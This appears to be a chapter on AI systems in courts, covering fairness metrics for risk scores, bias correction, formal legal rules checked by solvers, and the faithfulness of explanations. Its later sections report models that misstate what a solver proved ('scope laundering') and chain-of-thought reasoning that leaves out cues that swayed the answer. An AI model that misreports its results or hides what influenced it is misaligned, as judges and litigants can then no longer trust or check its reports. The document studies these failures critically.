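If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, and their false-positive rates can differ only because of p/(1 − p). With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3, a group with a base rate of 50% has a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 47%. For a group with a base rate of 30%, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%.

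The same result appears in a count of 300 people per group. In the group with the 50% base rate, 150 people reoffend and 105 of them have a high score, as do 70 of the 150 who do not reoffend. In the other group, 90 people reoffend and 63 of them have a high score, as do 42 of the 210 who do not reoffend. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend, but those who do not reoffend are much more likely to have a high score in the first group (about 47%) than in the second (20%).

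A developer can choose which of the three measures will differ between the groups. The table shows how each choice affects the group with the 50% base rate when the group with the 30% base rate is held at a PPV of 60%, an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 20%.

| Measures the developer makes equal | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 60% | 30% | 47% |
| PPV and FPR | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| FNR and FPR | 78% | 30% | 20% |

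In the second row, the program misses 105 of the 150 reoffenders in the group. In the third row, "high risk" means a 78% chance of reoffending for one group and a 60% chance for the other, so a judge who treats the label the same way for both will be too harsh on the group with the lower base rate. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

Different base rates explain only part of the gap in false-positive rates that ProPublica found. If 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffend, and both groups have the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also gave high scores to a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Northpointe could have reduced the difference,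 but only by missing more Black reoffenders or giving up equal predictive value.

Unequal false-positive rates lead to unequal punishment when courts give longer sentences to people with high scores. Suppose a law allows 12 to 24 months, and a court gives everyone with a high score the maximum and everyone else the minimum. By Chouldechova's formula, the average sentences of people in the two groups who would not have reoffended differ by the sentencing range times the difference in false-positive rates. With rates of 47% and 20%, the difference is 12 months × 0.27, or about three months.

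Judges do not follow scores mechanically. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues reported in 2024 that using COMPAS in Broward County reduced confinement in every demographic group but widened the differences between racial groups.

The base rates may be biased, because the data show only the reoffending that the authorities recorded. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show base rates of 40% and 30%. A score that predicted these records perfectly would satisfy all three measures but still rate one group as more dangerous, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. This error, like the missing outcomes of jailed defendants in bail data, does not show up in any test that uses the same records.

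### Why deleting the characteristic is not enough

COMPAS does not take race as an input, so it would pass a counterfactual test that changes only the defendant's race. Its false-positive rates still differed between racial groups.

Other inputs can stand in for a deleted characteristic. Suppose a court removes ethnicity from its data but keeps the defendant's district, and 80% of defendants in one ethnic group but only 20% in another live in the north of the city, where rearrests were more common. A program that marks only defendants from the north as high risk will mark the first group at four times the rate of the second. If the court deletes the district as well, employment, education or age at first arrest may still provide much of the same information.

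Text contains even more details that can stand in for a protected trait such as gender. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, asked four models how to divide the children's time between divorcing parents under Czech law. One version of the case named the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. But Parent2 had still taken parental leave and earned less, and the researchers acknowledge that a model could infer gender from either fact.

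Replacing the parents' names with neutral labels did not make GPT-5 nano treat them equally. In the version with names, it gave Adam an average of 2% of the parenting time if he had repeatedly hurt Eve, and gave Eve 22% if she had repeatedly hurt him. With neutral labels the gap reversed, to 15% for Parent1 and 5% for Parent2. These are preliminary results from about 20 runs each, and the answers varied so much that part of the difference may be chance. A parent with clinical depression got nearly the same share whether that parent was Adam (47.5%) or Eve (48.8%).

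Removing every input that could stand in for a protected trait, such as ethnicity, would remove much of the information about the case. Earlier convictions, for example, may correlate with ethnicity, but judges must by law consider them at sentencing. A lawyer, rather than a statistician, has to decide which of these inputs the court may use.

Deleting a protected characteristic from the data also makes bias harder to find, because nobody can compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. *HALF* (2025) used test cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but the records for 47% of them did not give the applicant's gender, so it used another language model to infer gender from the judgments. A court can avoid this problem by keeping the characteristic in a separate file that auditors can read but the decision system cannot.

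### Correction before, during and after training

Developers can correct a system at several points. Before training, they can change the data, for example by reweighting it, which gives some past cases more influence than others. Suppose judges detained 300 of 500 defendants in one group and 200 of 500 in another. If detention had no link to group, judges would have detained 250 in each. The developer gives each detained person in the first group a weight of 250/300, or 0.83, and each released person a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, then swaps these weights for the second group. The weighted data no longer show a link between group and detention.

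Reweighting the training cases helps if the link between group and outcome came from prejudice. If defendants in one group faced more serious charges, the weights erase a difference that the law recognises, unless the developer calculates them separately for each type of charge. Correcting the training data may also fail to remove bias from language models. In JudiFair, some models' outputs changed with the parties' sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments do not usually mention. The models probably learned this from other texts, in which case cleaning up the judgments would not have removed it.

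During training, developers can add a penalty for unequal treatment, so that the program minimises

error + λ × |FPR₁ − FPR₂|

where λ sets how much accuracy they will give up for equality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used a related idea and included signals about bias in the training of AI graders. This reduced several common biases and preserved most of the graders' accuracy, but the study concludes that the problem is far from solved. The graders evaluated AI output, so the result shows that the technique can work without establishing that it works for sentencing.

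After training, developers can change the cutoff for "high risk" without changing the risk scores. Moving a single cutoff for everyone would not fix COMPAS's unequal error rates, which Chouldechova found across the whole range of cutoffs. Separate cutoffs for each group could equalise false positive rates, but some people with the same score would then get different labels because of their race. That would probably be unconstitutional in the United States.

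A court could have a language model propose a prison sentence for every version of a case, varying only the characteristics that should not affect the outcome, and then average the results. If the model gives 57 months to a defendant without savings and 60 to the same defendant with a million yuan, both would receive 58.5. Averaging removes the direct effect of the stated characteristic, whatever its size, but not the effect of other facts that act as proxies for it. The cost also rises quickly, because ten characteristics with two values each produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of a single case.

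Researchers are also trying to correct the model's internal calculations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for a pattern in these calculations where bias is concentrated, in order to detect and change it. It too studies AI graders, and the pattern behind a preference for long answers may have little in common with the one behind bias based on a defendant's ethnicity.

### Correction by prompting

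The simplest correction is to tell the model what to ignore. Hu and colleagues did not test this systematically, and they doubt that prompting alone would be enough. Bhargava and colleagues' results suggest that wording has a strong effect, since four of their six models treated people much more equally in criminal cases when asked what should happen.

That effect was not consistent across models and phrasings. Bhargava and colleagues compared how often models gave equal answers when asked what should happen and when asked what was likely. Averaged over the six subjects, the gap was 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but −0.14 for GPT-5.5, which gave equal answers more often when asked for a prediction. Removing a single word from a simplified prompt shifted a model's average gap by up to 0.46. A court that relies on a fairness instruction therefore has to test the exact wording on the exact model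 it uses.

An instruction can also overcorrect. When the researchers forced the models to choose between two equally qualified people, all six favoured whoever came first in the text. Averaged over both orders, the models' choices leaned towards the person from the disadvantaged group. Some theories of justice support using that preference as a tie-breaker for a job, but it is hard to see how a criminal court could justify it in a verdict.

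Prompts can also introduce bias. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Cho-Ying Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with detailed backgrounds and political views. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background was opposite to their own and more lenient towards similar ones. This shows that any role description in a court's prompt, even one as harmless as "an experienced judge from a rural district", needs its own counterfactual test. The study does not measure the models' own biases, because the instructions supplied the jurors' identities.

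### Who chooses the measure

Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A court can use her formula to work out what it gives up by choosing one measure over another, but not to decide which loss is worse. That depends partly on what the score is used for. If a high score leads to detention, a false positive deprives a person of freedom. If it leads to a place in a treatment programme, a false positive may give a person help they did not need, and a false negative does more harm.

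Existing law already addresses some of these questions. American rules against disparate treatment forbid treating a person differently because of race, which favours counterfactual tests and rules out separate cutoffs by race. Other laws, such as California's Racial Justice Act, give more weight to patterns across groups. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) examines AI tools that prepare sentencing statistics for defendants who bring claims under that act. The opinion of China's highest court requires products to be free of discrimination but does not name a measure, so two vendors could both claim to comply even if their systems treat the same defendant differently.

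Both sides' measures have merit in a bail case. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble can fairly object that people like him in another group are jailed by mistake half as often. A judge can fairly object that a score is useless if "high risk" means something different for each group. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is 2.6 to 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A court that accepted 15 would choose a much lower cutoff than one that accepted 2.6. A legislature or court can debate that ratio in public and state it in a rule. If neither does, the vendor sets the ratio by choosing the default cutoff.

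## Writing the law as formal rules

The biases of a language model are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read, so developers can correct them only indirectly. If a legal rule is written as code, a lawyer can read it line by line and change the line that is wrong. In the oldest systems of this kind, people wrote all the rules and entered all the facts. Newer ones combine the code with a language model and work in four steps:

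1. Someone formalises the rule. A lawyer and a programmer may do this by hand, or a language model may write a draft.
2. A language model reads the case file and extracts the facts the rule needs, such as dates and amounts.
3. A solver derives the result from the rule and the facts.
4. A language model turns the result into prose.

Only the third step is exact.

### One deadline in code

Suppose a statute requires a party to file an appeal within 30 days of service (the formal delivery of the judgment) unless the delay is excusable. In simple code:

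```
deadline   = service_date + 30 days
on_time    = filing_date <= deadline
admissible = on_time or delay_excusable
```

According to the file, the court served the judgment on 4 March 2026 and the party appealed on 7 April. The language model extracts these two dates. The solver adds 30 days to the first date to get the deadline, 3 April, and calculates that the appeal was four days late.

The result now depends on `delay_excusable`, which has to be true or false. Suppose the party's lawyer spent the last week of March in hospital, but a colleague in the same office could have filed the appeal. No calculation can settle whether that excuses the delay, so either a judge or the language model has to set the value. If the model sets it, the result is no more reliable than the model's answer, however exact the rest of the code is.

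Even the dates involve legal choices. 3 April 2026 was Good Friday. In a country where Good Friday and Easter Monday are public holidays and deadlines that fall on a holiday move to the next working day, the last day for the appeal was Tuesday 7 April. The appeal was on time, but the solver will classify it as late because the code has no rule for holidays. A wrong date in the facts can cause the same error. If 4 March was only the date printed on the judgment, and the party received it on 9 March, the deadline was 8 April.

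### What a solver proves

Many of these systems use Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of statements true together. To test a conclusion C, the software gives Z3 the rules R, the facts F and the negation of C. If no values make R ∧ F ∧ ¬C true, C follows from the rules and the facts. In the example, if the judge has set `delay_excusable` to false, the statement "the appeal is admissible" contradicts the rest, so the solver has proved that the appeal is inadmissible. If nobody has set the value, the solver finds one value that makes the appeal admissible and another that makes it inadmissible. The software should then report that the question is open.

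*Closing the Loop* (2026) gives three reasons to trust this kind of checker. It is a small program, so people can inspect it for bugs. The language model cannot influence it, because the checker works only on the formal rules. And for the simple arithmetic that most legal rules need, Z3's methods are sound, meaning that any contradiction Z3 reports is real.

The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the formalisation and the facts supplied. It cannot show that the formalisation matches the statute or that the facts are true, because the solver only compares the statements it receives with each other. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CPUNeSy* that a valid derivation from a false premise is as convincing as an invented argument.

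Their own system therefore lets the language model enter starting facts, such as the date of service, but not conclusions, such as "the appeal is admissible". In one experiment, a language model also rechecked each fact against the source. This removed a quarter of the wrong answers on which two runs of a DeepSeek model had agreed, but the system then left more questions unanswered. Rechecking helps less when the second reading repeats the misunderstanding of the first.

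### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, often in a different article. Translating each sentence separately causes trouble:

```
rule 1: if the appeal is late, reject it
rule 2: if the delay is excusable, hear it
```

The general rule and its exception both apply to a late appeal with a good excuse, and they contradict each other. Default logic resolves this by letting the exception block the general rule. *Catala* (2021), which introduced a programming language of that name for legislation, writes such a rule as a : b / c, meaning that c holds if a holds and b is consistent with the known facts. Here a is "the appeal is late", b is "the delay is not excusable" and c is "reject the appeal". If nothing in the file shows an excuse, the program rejects the appeal. Once the judge accepts an excuse, the program withdraws that conclusion.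 Ordinary logic does not allow this, because a new fact can never remove a conclusion that already follows.

The default also determines who loses when there is no evidence. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes PROLEG, a language that represents the burden of proof by giving a conclusion a default value. If the appellant must prove the excuse, the default is "not excusable". Another language, s(LAW), produces several answers where the law is ambiguous or gives an official discretion. For the late appeal, it could return "admissible if a hospital stay counts as an excuse, otherwise inadmissible".

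Two statutes can also conflict without either being an exception to the other. In LexGuard, a system that Chen, Cai and colleagues present in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), a solver first finds every provision whose conditions the facts meet. The system then chooses between them using priority rules, such as ranking a higher law over a lower one and a specific provision over a general one. These rules can conflict too. Suppose an old statute gives consumers 60 days to appeal and a newer general statute gives everyone 30. Consumers get 60 days if the specific law prevails, but 30 if the newer law does. Somebody has to rank the two principles before the program can run, and lawyers may disagree on how.

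### Rules that are mostly arithmetic

The best results come from texts with few vague words. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) had a language model translate each of four commercial contracts once into a fixed graph of conditions and formulas. A small model, GPT-5 mini, then only had to pick the relevant clauses and pass the facts to the resulting program. The comparison models, GPT-5.2 (with and without extended reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the full contract for every transaction.

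The test used 400 simulated transactions. The correct answers came from code written independently of the graphs and based on lawyers' readings of the contracts. The combined system was right in 99.5% of cases, and the language models were right in 58.0% to 82.8%. Most of the gap came from a freight contract with 76 combinations of conditions and price brackets. On that contract, the combined system scored 98% and the best language model 46%. On each of the other three contracts, at least one language model scored 91% or more.

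The language models rarely got the arithmetic wrong. In 71% of their errors, they applied a calculation to the wrong condition, such as charging one weight class at another's rate. Both of the combined system's errors came from GPT-5 mini, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out some of the facts.

The task Sójka and Kowalczyk call adjudication is closer to checking invoices, because nobody disputed the facts and the contracts set the prices by formula. Both authors also work for the company that sells the system. The results are good evidence for using code to calculate court fees, interest or deadlines, but they provide little evidence about disputes over whether a party acted in good faith.

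### L4L and Chinese criminal law

A criminal code mixes fixed thresholds with matters of judgment. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system for Chinese criminal cases. Language models first translate the criminal code and its official interpretations into formal rules. Two more models then read the case, one instructed to argue for conviction and the other for acquittal, and each extracts facts and proposes provisions. The solver Z3 discards provisions whose conditions the facts contradict and calculates the range of lawful sentences. If the statements conflict, Z3 returns a smallest conflicting set, and a language model revises those statements before Z3 checks again. A final model, acting as judge, consults similar cases and writes the verdict and the sentence.

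In one example, a man named Gong sold MDMA for 1,000 yuan and later turned himself in. Under an official interpretation, more than 20 grams counts as a relatively large quantity. Both models entered 6 grams, so the solver ruled out the more severe clauses and set the maximum sentence at three years. The final model recommended a sentence close to the actual one of about a year, while a language model without the solver had proposed two years.

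However, the summary of the case gives the amount as 10 grams. Both amounts are below 20 grams, so the difference did not affect the range. The solver could not have detected the difference, and the two opposing models did not reveal it because they entered the same figure.

Chen and colleagues compared an earlier version of the system, then named L4M, with seven other systems. The table leaves out o4-mini and two Chinese legal models, none of which beat L4M on any of these measures. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a system's chosen provisions that are correct and R is the share of correct provisions that it finds. General provisions cover matters such as surrender or repeat offending, and specific provisions define the offences.

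| System | General provisions (F1) | Specific provisions (F1) | Sentencing error, months | Error with the correct provisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4M | 0.35 | 0.75 | 17.3 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 19.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.70 | 24.7 | 20.5 |
| GPT with retrieval | 0.15 | 0.65 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

L4M was clearly better at finding the general provisions, though an F1 of 0.35 is still low. The evidence that it predicts sentences better is weaker. It beat DeepSeek by only 2.8 months; the 4.1-month lead that Chen and colleagues report over the next best system is actually its lead over Claude. In both comparisons, the systems were given the correct provisions. When they had to find the provisions themselves, as they would in a real case, Claude's sentences were slightly more accurate than L4M's.

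It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the solver. L4M scored much worse without the solver, but the three scores reported for that version are identical to those of GPT with retrieval, so it may have lacked other parts of L4M too.

L4L keeps a clause if its conditions are satisfiable, which means only that the facts do not rule it out. If the weight of the drugs were missing, a solver could set it to 200 grams and keep the harshest clause. L4L fills such gaps with default values, including a default age of 18 or over for defendants. In a criminal trial, the safer test is whether the facts prove every condition of the clause, with any missing fact counting in the defendant's favour.

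Second, the developers test the formal rules on past cases and repair them when the results differ too much from what the courts decided. This catches mistakes in translating the law into rules. But if courts have been misapplying a provision, the repaired rule will contain their mistake while appearing to state the law.

### Machina Pauliana and the debtor's knowledge

The most informative test on vague terms is a small Dutch one involving Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act. When a company goes bankrupt, this article lets the insolvency practitioner, who manages what is left, undo certain earlier transactions that harmed the creditors. For example, a director may have sold himself the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and set off the price against a loan he says he made to the company. The practitioner can undo the sale if it was a voluntary legal act, it harmed the creditors,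 and the company knew or should have known that it would. If the buyer gave something in return, he too must have known or been in a position to know that the sale would harm the creditors. For certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge unless someone disproves it.

In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) wrote these rules by hand in Catala, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. They placed the code next to the statute's text so that a lawyer can compare the two. While writing the code, they found gaps in the law. For instance, if a company goes bankrupt on 29 February, it is unclear whether the year before the bankruptcy begins on 28 February or 1 March. The team chose 28 February, and in a close case that one-day difference could decide whether the law presumes knowledge.

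The vague terms remain as true-or-false inputs. A language model sets them after reading the facts and up to ten related judgments from a collection of 846. One input covers whether the act was voluntary, one covers harm to the creditors, and eight cover knowledge and its presumptions. Catala then combines the inputs into a verdict.

Boven and colleagues tested the system on ten court cases with three language models. It reached the same verdict as the court in seven cases with GPT-5.5, six or seven with Gemini 3.5 Flash (depending on how many judgments the model received), and six with Mistral Medium 3.5. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable accuracy figure, since seven matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Most of the cases came from a journal that publishes legally interesting judgments, so they were probably harder than average. The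 study did not test a language model without the Catala rules, or a program that always gives the same verdict, so it cannot show whether the rules improved the results.

Scores varied widely across the individual inputs. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 0.88 on whether the act was voluntary and 0.80 to 0.86 on harm to the creditors, but no model scored above 0.25 on knowledge. Adding earlier judgments made little difference, though the models could then cite them. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions about harm.

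In case JOR 2014/78, all three models classified the debtor's knowledge as unproven when given five judgments to consult. Catala applied the rule correctly to that input and concluded that the transaction could stand. The court had decided the opposite because it treated the knowledge as established. The other side had not sufficiently disputed it, which was hard to infer from what the models had received. A programmer could add a rule that insufficiently disputed claims count as true, but the system would still need each party's statements and a way to determine whether the denial was sufficient.

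In the same case, the code caught an error in Mistral's explanation, which relied on the presumption of knowledge and placed a 2005 transaction within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy. Catala compared the dates and rejected the presumption. But the false statement stayed in the explanation, so a reader would have seen a reason that played no part in the verdict.

### Errors in translation

Boven and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, which is slow. Language models are faster but make mistakes that a lawyer may not notice. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used models to translate American tax law into Prolog, an older logic programming language. The code was a usable starting point but contained many errors and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) found that models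 did not consistently separate a general rule from its subrules, and that they sometimes narrowed or distorted a provision.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of such errors, tested five models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. The models had to decide whether a clause supported a claim, contradicted it or left it open. A claim counted as supported only if it had to be true whenever the clause was true. The study compared three methods. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated the text into logic and then predicted the solver's answer. In the third, the researchers ran the Z3 solver on the translation.

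| Model | Direct answer | Model's answer from its own logic | Z3's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common answer would score 48%. When Z3 ran the models' translations, three of the five models scored no higher than that, or barely higher, partly because some of their code did not work. Even after three repair attempts, 28.7% of Llama's outputs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were unusable, compared with none of Claude's. Claude was also the only model that scored higher with Z3 than when it answered directly.

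The solver often answered "left open" because the translation lacked an assumption that the conclusion needed, so its low scores do not mean that it reasoned badly. The models tended to supply such assumptions themselves, which sometimes led them to the right answer. In other cases they invented rules. One clause only required each party to return materials on request, but the translation also contained permissions and obligations that continued after the contract ended.

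A language model's output may also state that the logic supports or contradicts a claim when the solver Z3, given the same logic, establishes neither. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". The rate was 15.3% for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid code is excluded. A court should therefore accept a solver's result only from software that ran the solver, never from a language model's account of it.

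Human experts are also an imperfect standard. The two annotators in the study agreed on 81% of the examples. Most of their disagreements were about whether a clause supported a claim or left it open, which depends on how much a reader may assume.

### Hart's vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of this difficulty in a 1958 article and in his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). Suppose a rule forbids vehicles in a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car is one. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area of doubt. A judge can use logic to get from "this is a vehicle" to "this is forbidden", but not to decide whether the toy car is a vehicle.

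A longer definition would not remove the doubt, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until a case arises they have not decided which of their aims matters more. The judge then has to choose, for instance, between quiet in the park and children's enjoyment of toy cars. But Hart thought that most cases fall within the core, and his account allows wide use of formal rules for those.

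By Hart's argument, the combined systems leave the hardest part of the decision outside the logic when they take a vague term as a true-or-false input. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of an ambulance in a park that bans vehicles. A judge would ordinarily compare several definitions, consider the purpose of the rule and explain her choice. If a language model only returns "true", the program still works as intended, even though nobody has given a reason for that answer.

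Supporters of formalisation reply that it makes these choices visible. Chen and colleagues argue that a trustworthy system can leave room for discretion if it makes interpretive choices explicit and open to review. In the late appeal, a prose judgment could mix the dates and the excuse in one paragraph, but the code has a separate line for `delay_excusable`, so a judge can ask who filled it in and on what basis.

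Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, offer evidence for this reply. They had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law and used a solver to find the combinations of facts on which any two versions gave different results. A language model then turned some of these into short cases for a lawyer to read. One concerned an AI system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. The models' versions were split about evenly on whether Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits it, and legal commentators disagree on the same point. A court could use this method to learn about such a dispute before the program decides any cases.

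But the study also found that versions with almost the same structure still disagreed on many cases, so a lawyer comparing the code line by line could easily miss the difference. The method finds only points on which the versions differ, so it cannot detect a questionable choice that all nine models make. And because a language model matched concepts across the versions, some of the disagreements may come from its mistakes.

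Making a choice of interpretation visible also does not settle who may make it. If a programmer defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the toy car is banned in every park before any judge has considered it. Leaving the term as an open input avoids this, but a judge then has to decide in each case whether something is a vehicle. To reduce that work, Wang and colleagues suggest that when the solver cannot reach a conclusion, it could look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would allow one, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. For the late appeal, the judge would only have to decide whether a lawyer's hospital stay excuses the delay when a colleague could have filed. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested this with lawyers.

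## Reasons: whether an explanation shows how the result was reached

In the Dutch bankruptcy test, a reader could spot the false reason in Mistral's explanation by comparing it with the code's result. A language model that decides without such code leaves no record to compare its explanation with.

### One sentence, three explanations

Suppose an AI system recommends 30 months in prison for a burglary, under an imaginary statute that allows one to four years. Its stated reasons are that the defendant has two earlier burglary convictions and that a family was at home during the break-in. A court could want three different things from this explanation.

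A legal justification gives reasons that the law accepts and the facts support. The burglar's explanation is sound if both facts are true and the statute lets courts consider them.

A faithful explanation states what produced the output. Suppose a system recommends a 30-month sentence for a defendant with no job or fixed address, and its explanation mentions neither fact. A tester reruns the case with a defendant who has both, and the recommendation drops to 24 months. The first defendant's poverty therefore accounts for six of the 30 months. Although the explanation gives a sound justification for the sentence, it is a false account of how the system reached it.

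To contest the recommendation, the man needs to know that the court used a system and which facts went into it. If one of the convictions belongs to his brother, a list of those facts lets him prove the mistake, even if nobody can explain the calculation. But he could not learn from the list how much his missing address counted against him.

### Models simple enough to read

The most dependable way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model whose whole calculation fits on a page. The burglary program might look like this:

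```
12 months
+ 3 for each earlier burglary
+ 6 if someone was at home
+ 6 if the defendant has no job or no fixed address
```

The calculation, 12 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 30, is then also the explanation. A defence lawyer can read the last line and object to it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with readable models rather than opaque ones that are explained afterwards. One of her examples was a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted rearrest in the Broward County data about as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and can argue about whether it should.

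A readable model can still be unfair. A missing address may be a proxy for ethnicity, and nothing in the program explains why it adds six months rather than two. These models also work only after someone has reduced the case to a few fields, so they cannot be used to assess a witness statement. Fitting a simple model to someone else's decisions does not show how that person reached them. The decision trees for the Harris County magistrates matched most of their bail decisions, but the magistrates may have reasoned differently.

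### Scores for the influence of each input

For larger models, developers often calculate how much each input contributed to the result. The simplest method changes one input at a time, as in a counterfactual test. In the burglary program, giving the man a job changes nothing because he still has no fixed address, and giving him an address changes nothing because he still has no job. Both inputs get a score of zero, although together they added six months.

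Shapley values avoid this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the effects. If the missing job comes first, it adds six months and the missing address adds none. In the opposite order, the missing address adds all six. Each input therefore gets three months, and the total is right. But a judge who reads these scores could conclude that finding work would shorten the recommendation by three months, when it would not shorten it at all.

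The scores also depend on whom the developer compares the defendant with. His two convictions add six months compared with a burglar who has none, but only three compared with a burglar who has one. Scoring is also difficult with a language model because the input is thousands of words of connected text, and deleting one word can change the meaning of a whole paragraph.

### A language model's written reasoning

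Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, but so can everything else in the input, and the chain of thought may leave some of it out. If a model gives the criminal sentence before the reasons, the reasons cannot have affected it.

Researchers test written reasoning by planting a cue. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the method goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. It has three steps:

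1. Ask the model a question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert would choose B.
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of models that anyone can download. It tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once without a cue and once with each of six kinds of cue. The cues influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a cue. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue in these influenced answers ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

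In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found disclosure rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, using the same six kinds of cue. The best newer models therefore seem to disclose cues much more often, though part of the difference may come from the scoring. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

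Which text the judge reads matters even more. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Keywords are also a crude measure, since a model can mention a cue and then reject it. Either way, a judge whose software displays only the final answer would see no acknowledgment of the cue about seven times in ten.

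The models least often disclosed the influence of cues that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and cues that exploited their tendency to agree with the user (53.9%). The second kind could easily arise in court. A judge who types "I am inclined to detain this man, please analyse the file" gives the model such a cue, and the analysis may follow her view without disclosing its influence.

Whether a model acknowledges a cue also depends on what the cue does. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, from August 2026, reports that faithfulness also varies with the cue's position and phrasing. A vendor's single figure for faithfulness would therefore mean little without details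 of the cues used in the test.

Developers can also train models to mention cues. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes tests on kinds of cue absent from training, such as a claim that several other AI models agreed on an answer. It also reproduces instructions from earlier work for rewriting a model's reasoning so that it mentions the cue naturally. Such training could reveal real influences, but it could also teach a model to write plausible admissions, so a court would still have to check any admission by changing the input.

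Written reasoning can still be useful. A judge who reads in it that the prosecutor's request raised the sentence has learned something important. But if the reasoning doesn't mention the request, that is only weak evidence that the request had no effect, and a planted cue tests only an influence that somebody thought of. Young's questions came from general knowledge and science exams, so the rates for legal decisions could be quite different.

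### Checking a stated reason against the statute

Another approach leaves the model's workings aside and checks whether its stated reason is legally valid. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, first released in December 2025, did this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends benefits, it must send the person a notice that gives the legal basis. The method works in four steps:

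1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates the CalFresh regulations into formal rules, each linked to its source.
2. The same model translates the reason in the notice into the same vocabulary.
3. Software extracts the facts, such as income and household size, from the record of the person's appeal.
4. A solver checks the rules, the facts, the reason and the outcome for contradictions and names the rules involved.

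In the main example, a county stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082, so the solver found the notice consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction with the income rule.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases this way, each with its real outcome and with the opposite one. The solver gave the expected answer in 97.7% of the tests. It identified the rule involved less accurately, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

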